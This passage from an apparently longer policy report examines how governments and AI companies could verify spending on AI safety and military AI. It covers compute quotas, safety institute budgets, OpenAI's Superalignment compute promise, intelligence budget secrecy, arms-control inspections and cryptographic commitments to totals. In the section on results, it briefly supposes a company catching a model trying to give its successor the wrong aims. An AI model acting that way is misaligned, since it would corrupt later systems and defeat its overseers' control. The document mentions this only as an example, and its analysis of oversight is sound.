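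A more recent proposal covers computing power instead of money. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. This would be a drastic change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on compute went on something other than serving paying customers.

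### What governments give their safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its budget should be the easiest safety spending to compare, but governments announce these budgets for different periods. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* collected the figures available around September 2024.

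| Body | Sum announced | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million | Described in two ways |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | One year, 2024–25 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up money, no end date |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years, 2024–29 |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Set-up grant from 2022, no end date |
| Japanese institute | Unclear | |
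| French evaluation centre | Unclear | |

Only the American and Canadian entries give clear yearly amounts, $10 million and C$10 million respectively. The British entry is the largest and the most confusing. The Centre for Future Generations' table lists £100 million "secured until 2030", which would be about £14 million a year from 2023. The accompanying text describes more than £100 million of initial investment and a separate promise to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding until 2030, which together could be worth several times as much.

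The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) used these figures to argue that the United States was neglecting its institute. The American commitment was the smallest in total, but it covered a single year and exceeded Canada's yearly amount of about $7 million. To include the EU, the Center for AI Policy had to assume that the €46.5 million would last five years, or €9.3 million a year. Over two years, it would be €23 million a year. The group acknowledged the problem and called American funding "middling at best" on a yearly basis. Its comparison with private investment was a better argument, since far more private money goes into AI in the United States than in any of the other countries.

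The institutes also do different jobs. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI law, so part of its budget pays for regulation. Singapore's centre predates the institute and had a wider remit. A government might also pay for safety research through its science agencies, and none of these sums would include that spending.

These 2024 figures don't show what governments give their institutes in 2026. South Korea, India and China launched bodies after the comparison came out. China's is a network of existing universities and institutes, so its members probably pay much of its cost from their own budgets. A reviewer would have to ask each member what it spent.

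The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, earlier recommended that it have a staff of 184, and in 2026 asked Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. That is 3 per cent of the president's request for federal AI research. For safety to reach a third of the request, the government would need to spend about 11 times as much on it, or make up the difference by classifying existing federal research as safety research.

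### Work that fits both labels

If a company reports that it spent $1 billion on safety, an auditor could check the invoices and payroll to confirm that it spent the money. Deciding whether the work counts as safety is harder, and some of the most expensive work in AI could reasonably be classified either way.

Training a model to follow instructions, for example, serves both safety and commercial purposes. A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on examples and human ratings so that it answers questions and refuses some dangerous requests. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary submission to the OECD, lists aligning models to human preferences among the company's ways of reducing risk. The same training also makes the model useful enough to sell. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred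 answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. An auditor would struggle to count only the training on refusals, because a single training run can teach a model to answer an ordinary chemistry question and to refuse one about nerve gas.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has a stronger claim to count as safety work because researchers hope to use it to detect a model that is hiding its aims. But an engineer who learns which parts of a model do useful work could also use that knowledge to make the model faster or correct its mistakes. This might happen a year after the research, when the accounts are already closed. The auditor would then have to reclassify some of the spending if the test is how the company used the research, but not if the test is what the researchers intended.

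Cyber defence may be the hardest of these to classify. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help an attacker break in. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues included tools against cyberattacks in the research they wanted companies to fund, so a company could count such a model towards the third they proposed it spend on safety. The American government classifies AI research on defending networks as cybersecurity. The same project could therefore count as AI safety under the scientists' proposal but fall outside the core AI figure in the American accounts.

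An invented company with an R&D budget of $10 billion shows how much these choices matter.

| Work | Cost | Safety share if the company counts this and everything above it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and research on controlling models | $0.3 billion | 3 per cent |
| Testing before release and filters against misuse | $0.9 billion | 12 per cent |
| Cyber defence | $0.8 billion | 20 per cent |
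| Training to follow instructions | $1.5 billion | 35 per cent |

Depending on how it defined safety spending, the company could report anything from 3 to 35 per cent without inventing any expenses, and it would meet the one-third minimum only under the broadest definition.

Gan points out that outsiders can generally detect and measure compute more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. AI Futures Project agrees that a regulator would struggle to distinguish the two, partly because companies know more about their own work and partly because most research is probably a mixture of both. In modelling their own proposal, its forecasters assumed that the 25 per cent of compute set aside for safety would advance capability as much as an extra 5 per cent used directly for capability research. Since they had left only 5 per cent for capability research, this assumption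 doubled the effective amount of compute for it. They had no measurement to support their estimate, but any figure above zero means that a minimum for safety research also advances capability.

Under one proposal, auditors would only need to check that companies had published the work they did on their safety compute, rather than judge its purpose. Companies would have to publish the results and code from everything they ran on this compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that secretly used it for capability research would pay for all of the work, but its competitors would benefit too. The minimum for safety compute would begin at about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. It would rise once the arrangement seemed to be producing progress on safety without too much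 progress on capability.

However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, and safety research on outdated systems is less useful. The problem would be greater between rival states. Publication would discourage the United States from labelling capability work as safety, because China could read the results. But it would also give American officials a reason to withhold safety work on the most advanced models, which is the work other countries would most like to see. AI Futures Project suggests that auditors instead read the work privately and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. This would protect secrets but bring back the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

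### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to set aside a share of resources for AI safety. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than promised, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

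Kahn's sources were anonymous, and many feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, since departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". None of Kahn's sources disputed that there was a shortage, but they disagreed about its timing. Five said it worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

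It isn't certain that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the company had never set clear rules for calculating the 20 per cent. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of all the company's compute would shrink as the company grew. The table shows that share for each year under each interpretation, assuming that OpenAI began with 100 units of compute and doubled its total every year.

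| Year | Company's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units a year, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The first interpretation gives the team four times as much compute as either of the others. Under the last one, the 1 to 2 per cent that the New Yorker reported would have been on schedule for the first year. So although there is strong evidence that the team was short of compute, nobody could prove from the wording alone that OpenAI had missed a deadline.

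An auditor would have needed an inventory of OpenAI's compute on the day of the promise, including whether "secured" covered chips it had ordered but not received. OpenAI would have had to agree a yearly schedule and say whose work counted. The auditor could then have compared the schedule with the logs of OpenAI's computing clusters, which record the jobs each team runs. The logs would need to be in units of computing power rather than chip-hours, because chips differ in speed. If a fifth of a company's chips are a third as fast as the rest, a team using only those has 20 per cent of the chips but about 8 per cent of the computing power.

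OpenAI's promise would have been hardest to verify after it disbanded the team, because it had promised the compute to an effort that could continue elsewhere in the company. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike, they described an approach with more emphasis on testing models during development and "harmony of safety and capabilities". If that testing counted towards the promise, OpenAI could have come much closer to 20 per cent without giving long-term research any more compute.

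### Looking for relabelled money

A reviewer who checks capability spending has to look for chips and payments that a government left out, while the main problem with safety spending is that a government may report other work as safety work. Safety spending is easier to check in one respect, because a government that wants credit for it has a reason to provide evidence, and other governments can agree to count only the spending that evidence supports.

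The most useful evidence would be how each project was classified the year before. Suppose a company's reported safety spending rises from $500 million to $2 billion. If $1.5 billion of the total is instruction training that the company used to call product development, its safety work has not grown. The reviewer should ask for several years of accounts under the same definitions and a list of every project that changed category.

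Staff numbers provide a rough check on claimed safety spending. In a survey of AI companies, Future of Life Institute (2025) asked how many researchers and engineers worked on safety. One company listed three people on a safety engineering team and one on product safety. Another said that the information was confidential. If a company with four safety staff claimed to spend a fifth of its budget on safety, reviewers would have good reason to question the claim.

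Spending on AI safety is becoming harder to verify separately as AI systems do more research themselves. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. It cites the result as evidence that AI companies are automating their research. Anthropic could classify the project as safety research because of the problem it addressed, while a rival government might see it as a test of capability.

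Reviewers also need to check the total from which a company or government calculates its safety share. A company that spends $1 billion on safety and $19 billion on other R&D has a safety share of 5 per cent. If it leaves out half of the other R&D, its reported share rises to almost 10 per cent. Chip counts and company accounts can help to establish the total, but not how much of it went to safety. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and other uses, so there may be no separate safety hardware to inspect. Rerunning a sample of jobs, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would confirm what the chips had calculated but not why the company wanted the result.

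Governments could avoid some arguments over what counts as safety spending by reporting cyber defence, training models to follow instructions, and other kinds of work separately, as aid donors do with the cost of housing refugees at home. They would still disagree about what safety is, but each could calculate a total using its own definition. The accounts should also show grants to companies, or a $50 million grant could be counted twice, as safety spending by both the government and the company.

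### What companies tell the OECD

The OECD already runs a system for AI companies to describe their safety work publicly. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 for companies to show how they follow it.

One section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* covers research and investment in safety through four open-ended questions. The first is about how the organisation advances research and investment in many areas, including security, fairness and interpretability. The others cover identifying AI-generated content, taking part in joint safety research, and reducing social and environmental risks. Organisations can answer all four without giving a spending figure, a staff count or a share of their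 budget.

OpenAI gave no total for its safety spending in its April 2025 answers. It wrote that it invests "heavily" in internal research on safe deployment, and listed areas such as adversarial testing, interpretability and the prevention of misuse. It also mentioned grants and fellowships for outside researchers, but not their size. For the question about joint research and investment in safety, it referred readers to an earlier answer about labelling AI-generated content, where the only sum is a $2 million fund, shared with Microsoft, for education about AI.

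An honest company could have written the same answers whether it spent $10 million or $1 billion on safety. The OECD would not have asked which amount was right, because it publishes submissions without reviewing or verifying them. It also tells organisations not to include confidential information, so a company that considers the size of its safety team confidential has to leave it out.

Participation has grown since the first analysis, OECD (2025), which drew on submissions from 20 organisations. Five more had reported by the end of that year. In May 2026, OECD (2026) announced a second version of the questionnaire, with different questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them. From October to 19 November 2026, the OECD published another 35 reports, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Participants also include the Paris transport operator RATP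 and a preparatory school in South Korea, which have little to do with frontier spending. None of the organisations on OECD's list is from China.

Brookings sees the wide participation as a sign that the framework could become an important advance in international governance. Its main value for spending is that companies have become used to answering the same questions in public. The OECD could ask developers for their total R&D spending and how much they spend on a few kinds of safety work. Companies could leave the questions blank, but readers would see which companies did.

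The Institute for Progress found that American law places few requirements on companies to disclose how they divide their compute between tasks. It wants companies to publish this voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate. Its suggested breakdown separates stages of training, other research and commercial use, but has no line for safety, so a company could publish all of it without revealing what share of its compute goes to safety.

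### Are results a better test than sums?

The main objection to accounting for safety spending is that the money may not make anything safer. AI Futures Project calls its own compute shares imperfect proxies for the real goal of lowering risk. If a company catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims, the best response may be to withdraw the model until the problem is solved. The company could lose a lot of sales without adding anything to its safety budget. A company might also choose a design that is slower but easier to monitor, and the extra cost would appear as ordinary computing.

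The timing of safety spending also matters. Gan built a mathematical model of a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers while its systems advance from automating programming to surpassing top human experts. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk, so early work protects against more of the danger. Under one set of assumptions, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from an example by AI Futures Project, so the result depends on a guess about the danger. The argument for spending early applies more generally, and a promise like OpenAI's is weaker if most of the compute could arrive in the fourth year.

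The source of the compute also matters in Gan's model. A company can triple its safety share by taking compute from customers or from capability research. Its safety accounts would look the same in both cases, but only taking compute from capability research slows the development of more dangerous models. Slower development gives safety research more time, though it also prolongs the risk from models already in use. Governments would therefore also need to know what a company had cut to increase its safety share.

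The AI Futures Project would prefer the government to limit risk directly. Outside experts with full access to each company would estimate the risk from its work, and the company would have to keep that risk below a ceiling, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward whatever reduces risk, including measures that cost nothing.

But an estimate of that kind is much harder to verify than a budget. Experts have no record of past AI catastrophes to compare it with, and one could put the monthly risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 5 per cent without either making an arithmetic error. AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a hostile government could misuse their judgements. It also warns that a limit on near-term risk might do little for long-term research. An international arrangement would require the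 United States and China to accept the same assessors and let them inside their leading companies.

The objection is convincing if governments want to know whether a particular model is safe, because a country could meet any spending target and still release a dangerous system. The objection is weaker if governments want to share the cost of research that benefits everyone, because nobody can know in advance which projects will succeed. Reviewers could still ask what the money produced, such as test methods that other countries' institutes had tried and found useful.

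For cost-sharing, governments could start by counting safety spending that goes to other organisations. AI Futures Project would let companies meet their safety minimum by donating compute to independent non-profit groups, and a state could pay into a common fund or support another country's institute. The recipient could confirm the amount without either side having to open a frontier laboratory's accounts. The total would exclude the safety work that companies do on their own unreleased models, and that work may be the most valuable.

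## How far do secrecy and dual use limit what can be checked?

Governments keep some AI spending secret, and they could not neatly separate the military part of the rest even if they opened their accounts. Each problem makes the other worse, because an inspector needs more detail to tell military work from civilian work, but more detail also reveals more about a state's plans and weaknesses. Most ways to check spending without seeing everything start from a list that the state provides, so they do little to show that the list is complete.

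### What the United States keeps secret

The US government publishes two totals for its intelligence spending but almost no breakdown of either. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and other agencies. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $81.9 billion for it, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* adds $50.0 billion for intelligence that directly supports the armed forces.

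Outsiders can learn a little from the totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the previous year's national request as $81.9 billion and the military one as $33.6 billion. The national request therefore stayed the same, while the military one rose by $16.4 billion, or almost half. That increase is nearly six times the $2.8 billion that the president requested for AI research in the public accounts for fiscal 2026, but the totals don't show how much of it, if any, is for AI.

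The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* explains that most American intelligence money is also unlabelled within the defence budget. A foreign analyst could trust the defence total and still be misled by its individual line items.

For 50 years the US government kept even its total intelligence spending secret. The CIA released the first total, $26.6 billion for 1997, in a one-sentence reply to a lawsuit, as the Associated Press (1997) reported. George Tenet, the agency's director, released the 1998 total of $26.7 billion only after considering whether the change from 1997 would reveal a harmful trend. He refused to release the 1999 figure. Since 2007 a law has required the government to publish the national intelligence total every year.

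Steven Aftergood, the researcher who sued for many of these figures, told a court that releasing historical budget figures had exposed no operations and done no harm (Aftergood, 2004). He was a party to the case, however, and the public might never hear of any harm. The Department of War now accepts that publishing its own total endangers nothing, so the dispute is now over more detailed figures.

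### How a budget can expose a weakness

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, gave The Washington Post a 178-page summary of that year's secret US intelligence budget request, which showed how the $52.6 billion total was divided. The CIA's part was $14.7 billion, far more than outsiders had estimated, according to the Post's report in the Press Herald. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) lists $2.6 billion for covert action and $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. A press estimate had put the National Security Agency's budget at about $10 billion. Outside estimates were therefore much more accurate for the National Security Agency than for the CIA, but nobody outside could have known this before the leak.

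The budget also described what the money was for. It named China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Israel as priority targets for counterintelligence, and listed five "critical" gaps in American knowledge of North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. NPR reported that the agencies had made some progress on 38 of 50 "blind spots", which ranged from the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons to the abilities of China's next fighter jet. North Korean or Chinese officials could have used such a list to learn which of their secrets were still safe. The Post withheld about 90 per cent of the document for reasons like this.

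James Clapper, who then oversaw the US intelligence agencies, said their budgets were secret because foreign intelligence services could use them to work out American priorities, capabilities and methods. In a later court case, the CIA (2016) went further and refused to confirm or deny that its budget had any lines supporting Israel, because either answer would reveal something about its priorities and its relations with other governments.

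An invented AI budget for a defence ministry shows how this could happen without any description of the work.

| Line | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running models | $400 million | $400 million |
| Korean-language data | $5 million | $60 million |
| Protecting models from theft | $80 million | $20 million |
| Backup power for the main data centre | $15 million | $35 million |
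| Total | $500 million | $515 million |

A rival would learn almost nothing from the 3 per cent rise in the total. From the individual budget lines, it could guess that the ministry has a new interest in Korea, that its models have become easier to steal and that its main data centre has an unreliable power supply. Some of these guesses may be wrong, since the ministry might, for example, have bought all its security equipment last year, but the rival's spies would know where to look first.

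Many governments publish detailed military budgets. SIPRI found that 99 of the 175 countries with armed forces divided their 2021 military budgets into at least three categories. Germany's budget plan was 166 pages long and included payments to religious communities for soldiers' spiritual care. Every country that SIPRI classed as a high-performing democracy published a breakdown, compared with 19 per cent of authoritarian states. Authoritarian states seem unlikely to face so much more danger from disclosure, so some of their secrecy is probably meant more to avoid questions at home than to protect national security. Verifiers would have trouble telling these motives apart, since a government can cite national security in either case.

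### The argument over China's military budget

China announces a defence budget every year but gives little detail. The 2024 budget was about 1.67 trillion yuan, or roughly $230 billion. Foreign analysts generally think it leaves out several items, such as paramilitary police, the coast guard and some military research. The Chinese government denies hiding military spending.

Estimates of China's total military spending vary widely. In its 2024 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon put the total at between $330 billion and $450 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had estimated $711 billion for 2022, when the official budget was about $229 billion. But part of that gap came from adjusting for lower Chinese prices, so treating all of it as hidden spending would exaggerate how much China leaves out.

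The Pentagon's low and high estimates of China's military spending are $120 billion apart, too wide a range to show whether China spends $10 billion a year on a secret military AI project or nothing. Outsiders can't settle the question from research accounts either, because those include a large sum for science and technology that the finance ministry doesn't assign to any budget line.

### What companies won't disclose

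Companies have commercial reasons to keep their AI spending secret. A company that revealed what it paid for each chip would help competitors bargain with the same supplier. If it published its monthly training costs, competitors could guess when its next model was due. Stock-market rules require listed companies to publish their total capital expenditure, but not what they spend on each model.

Governments can overcome some of this secrecy at home. Tax offices already see private accounts, and FAS notes that the public broadly accepts the strict secrecy of tax returns. A statistical office could collect AI spending figures from companies on the same terms and publish only the national total.

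When a country has only a few frontier developers, even their total spending can reveal what one of them spent. Suppose a country has three and reports that they spent $90 billion between them. The first company knows that it spent $40 billion, so the other two must have spent $50 billion. If the second has told its investors that it spent $30 billion, the first can work out that the third spent $20 billion. Including smaller companies in the total would make this estimate less exact, but only slightly unless they spent a lot.

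Even if a foreign government accepted that American or Chinese companies had filled in their forms honestly, it might still suspect that officials had changed the total afterwards. Domestic confidentiality rules protect the companies but give foreigners no way to check the officials.

### When the military version looks like the civilian one

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Political scientists who compared 24 kinds of weapons technology, from early firearms to drones, explain part of the difference by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

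If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a state can pass off a weapon as a civilian product, so inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also widely used, inspectors who look closely will see a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. Technologies with both problems are the hardest to control.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the military and the economy |
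|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits that satellites could check | Warships and aircraft: limits checked from outside or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel and bomb material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons since the 1970s: almost no limits |

Nuclear power shows why the second property matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, so satellite images can't show which it is doing. States still accepted inspections, partly because an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy.

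Secrecy and dual use both made it hard to verify limits on anti-satellite weapons. In the late 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban weapons that could destroy satellites. The Soviet side repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle, since a craft that can reach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The United States said the shuttle was civilian but couldn't find a safe way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that many systems built for other purposes could attack satellites, and that inspections might reveal too much about American space technology.

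A technology can also become easier to control. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and the United States wanted on-site inspectors to check a proposed freeze. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets launched from large, well-known pads. The United States stopped asking for inspectors, and the two countries agreed on limits.

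The researchers place AI among the hardest cases and expect attempts to control military AI to fail. Their classification fits the history well, but they had to judge how easy it was to tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Some of the hard cases are also recent, and governments have had less time to negotiate treaties on drones and cyber weapons than on warships. The researchers suggest that governments limit what states do with AI, since victims and bystanders can often observe an attack even when nobody can inspect the software behind it. This approach would help with rules on warfare, but not with comparing budgets.

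### Who is a data centre for?

Secrecy and dual use both make AI spending hard to check. The same data centre might be used in one week to answer customers' questions, train a new model and analyse satellite photographs for the army. Some armed forces run their secret work in separate, guarded data centres. Inspectors could more easily assign the cost of those buildings to military use, but the owners would be much less willing to let them in.

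Even an honest accountant would have to choose how much of a shared data centre's cost to count as military spending. Suppose a centre costs $4 billion a year to run and the army uses 2 per cent of its chip-hours. The army's share by use is $80 million. If the company gave the army a discount, the contract price might be only $30 million. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the army's work might have added only $5 million in electricity and staff costs. None of these figures includes what the company spent on training the model before the army became a customer.

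The last omission is the most important. When a company spends $5 billion on a model for commercial reasons and the army then buys access for $20 million, the defence budget includes only the $20 million, although the army could never have built the system for that price. A rival could therefore read a complete and truthful defence budget and still greatly underestimate what the armed forces can do.

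China has an official policy of making such connections, called military-civil fusion. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to promote it. The policy encourages private companies and universities to work on military projects and to share research and equipment with the armed forces. American officials often cite it to justify export controls, arguing that any advanced chip sold to a Chinese company might be used by the army. Sceptics reply that the policy describes what the leadership wants, and that security licences and powerful state-owned arms companies have made it hard for private firms to win military work. A company's nationality alone doesn't show that it works for the army.

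The United States uses commercial AI for defence too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may spend much less than that, and even the full $800 million would be small beside what the four companies spend on their models. American law also lets the president order companies to put defence contracts first.

In both the United States and China, private investors pay for technology that the armed forces can use, and most of the cost never appears in a military budget. The accounting result is much the same despite a difference that matters for other purposes: American companies can challenge the government in court and in the press, while a Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse a request from the ruling party.

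### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections create a basic conflict between transparency and security. A rival must see enough to detect cheating, but what it sees may help it win a war or an arms race. They use this conflict to explain why two states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though they could keep the same balance of power and save money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could ease that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

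They set out the argument as a mathematical model in which one state might secretly arm and the other watches it. If the watching state relies on its own intelligence, an agreement can hold when:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states save through the agreement, G is what the cheat gains from succeeding rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ is slightly less than 1 because states care slightly less about the future than the present. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

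Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and δ is treated as 1. If a secret build-up has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the agreement needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detection. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to about 76 per cent. This is a problem for AI agreements, because a company that already owns the chips could quickly switch them to a forbidden project.

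More intrusive inspections raise the chance of detecting violations, but they also reveal more about the inspected state. Suppose that inspections giving more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would reveal so much that the rival would prefer to attack or outbuild that state. If an agreement requires at least a 44 per cent chance of detection, inspections that give between 44 and 60 per cent would satisfy both sides. If it requires more than 60 per cent, no level of inspection would satisfy both.

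Iraq in the 1990s is a stark example of how security concerns can limit inspections. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, which meant inspecting his palaces and the office in charge of hiding the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American intelligence officers had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. Iraq blocked inspections of these places, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it still had weapons of mass destruction, although it had none.

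The misreading shows the risk of treating refusal as proof of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as inspectors sometimes do with nuclear programmes. This rule would discourage obstruction, but it would also punish a state that had kept its promise and was hiding something else.

In the early 1930s, British officials opposed inspections of air and land forces partly because visitors would discover how few weapons and supplies the country had. France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, and the Admiralty feared that revealing the shortages would make the promise worthless. A government with a weak AI programme might likewise refuse to open its accounts to hide that it spends less than its allies and rivals believe.

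Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship during the years it took to build. Large data centres are similarly visible. But the work companies do inside them is more like aircraft production in the 1930s, which could switch quickly from civilian to military planes and which the powers never managed to limit.

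Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in American-Soviet negotiations throughout the Cold War. The three rivalries they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how often the conflict was decisive. They go too far in claiming that the Iraq war would not have happened without this conflict, since the American government had other reasons to want Saddam gone. But officials in several countries recorded the worry at the time, which is good evidence that it affected what they would accept.

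Most of their examples concern weapons, and a spending ledger is less dangerous to show than a missile factory. The risk depends on how much detail the ledger contains. Spending listed by site and supplier would be very useful to an inspector comparing it with satellite images, but an attacker could use the same list to work out which buildings mattered most and which supplier's equipment to sabotage.

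### Publishing totals and price ranges

The simplest way round the conflict between secrecy and verification is to publish total spending and keep the detail secret. The United States does this for intelligence, and several states give the UN a single figure for their armed forces. Publishing a total puts a claim on record that a government may later have to defend, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the figure is accurate and what the money was for.

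A single total for all AI spending, civilian and military, would remove the need to decide which part of a data centre was military. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar idea from the 1930s: the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made cheating easy to see but damaged their economies far too much. Reporting all AI spending would do little economic harm, but a ceiling on it would be closer to the vehicle ban, because it would restrict hospitals and banks as well as armies.

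Price ranges would protect commercial secrets. Two governments could agree that a class of chip costs between $25,000 and $35,000. A country that had bought 100,000 of them would report that number and show spending of $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, and no company would have to reveal its discount. Inspectors would still need to check the number of chips. The method would not work for salaries or research contracts, which have no standard unit, and it would hide the effect of export controls on what Chinese companies pay.

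Governments could also report their whole budget as a range, such as $10 billion to $20 billion. This would show the rough size of a programme, but a state could almost double its spending without leaving the range, and a small rise from $19.9 billion to $20.1 billion would look like a big change. Members of the US Congress declare their investments in ranges, but no state seems to have reported a military or AI budget to a rival in this way.

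### Letting someone else look

A trusted third party could see everything and report only whether the declaration was correct. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would, in theory, remove the conflict between secrecy and verification. But one side may fear that the inspectors will ignore cheating, and the other may fear that spies will join the inspection team, as they did in Iraq.

Some countries already audit their own secret spending without publishing the full accounts. In Britain, for example, the National Audit Office audits the accounts of the intelligence agencies, and the public sees only a summary. This shows that outsiders can check secret accounts, but not that rival states would trust the result, because the auditors work for the same state as the agencies.

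International nuclear inspectors have won that kind of trust. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They came to accept inspections partly because West Germany benefited from showing Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb. A government with no secret AI project might accept inspection of its budget for the same reason.

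A small team of accountants approved by both sides could check AI spending inside a finance ministry, taking no copies and reporting only whether the declared total is right to within 10 per cent. The rival would not learn what any payment was for. The team would still depend on officials to show it all the books. No international body seems to have audited one state's secret budget on behalf of a rival.

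States could instead admit a rival's inspectors and limit what they see. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final agreement allowed close inspection of only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides accepted the risk that some cheating might go unnoticed.

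An inspection of payments could follow the same principle. The inspected government would list every AI payment by date, amount and broad category, with the supplier's name covered. Inspectors would choose some at random and compare them with bank records. If 1 per cent of the payments on the list were false, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would learn little about the programme as a whole. The method would miss anything that officials had left off the list. Holzman's 1960s plan to sample Soviet budget payments, which the two governments never tried, had the same weakness.

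### Proving a total without showing the lines

A government can use cryptography to prove that a total is the correct sum of secret figures. It turns each line of its budget into a code that hides the amount but prevents anyone from changing it later. It then publishes the codes and the total, and anyone can check that they match.

A small example shows how. Both governments agree on the numbers 2, 3 and 23. For each line, the reporting government takes the amount *v* in billions of dollars, picks a secret random number *r*, and calculates:

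Code = remainder when 2ᵛ × 3ʳ is divided by 23

Suppose the first line is $3 billion and its random number is 4. The calculation gives 8 × 81 = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4. The second line is $5 billion and its random number is 2, which gives 32 × 9 = 288 and a remainder of 12. The government publishes the codes 4 and 12. It also announces that the amounts add up to 8 and the random numbers add up to 6.

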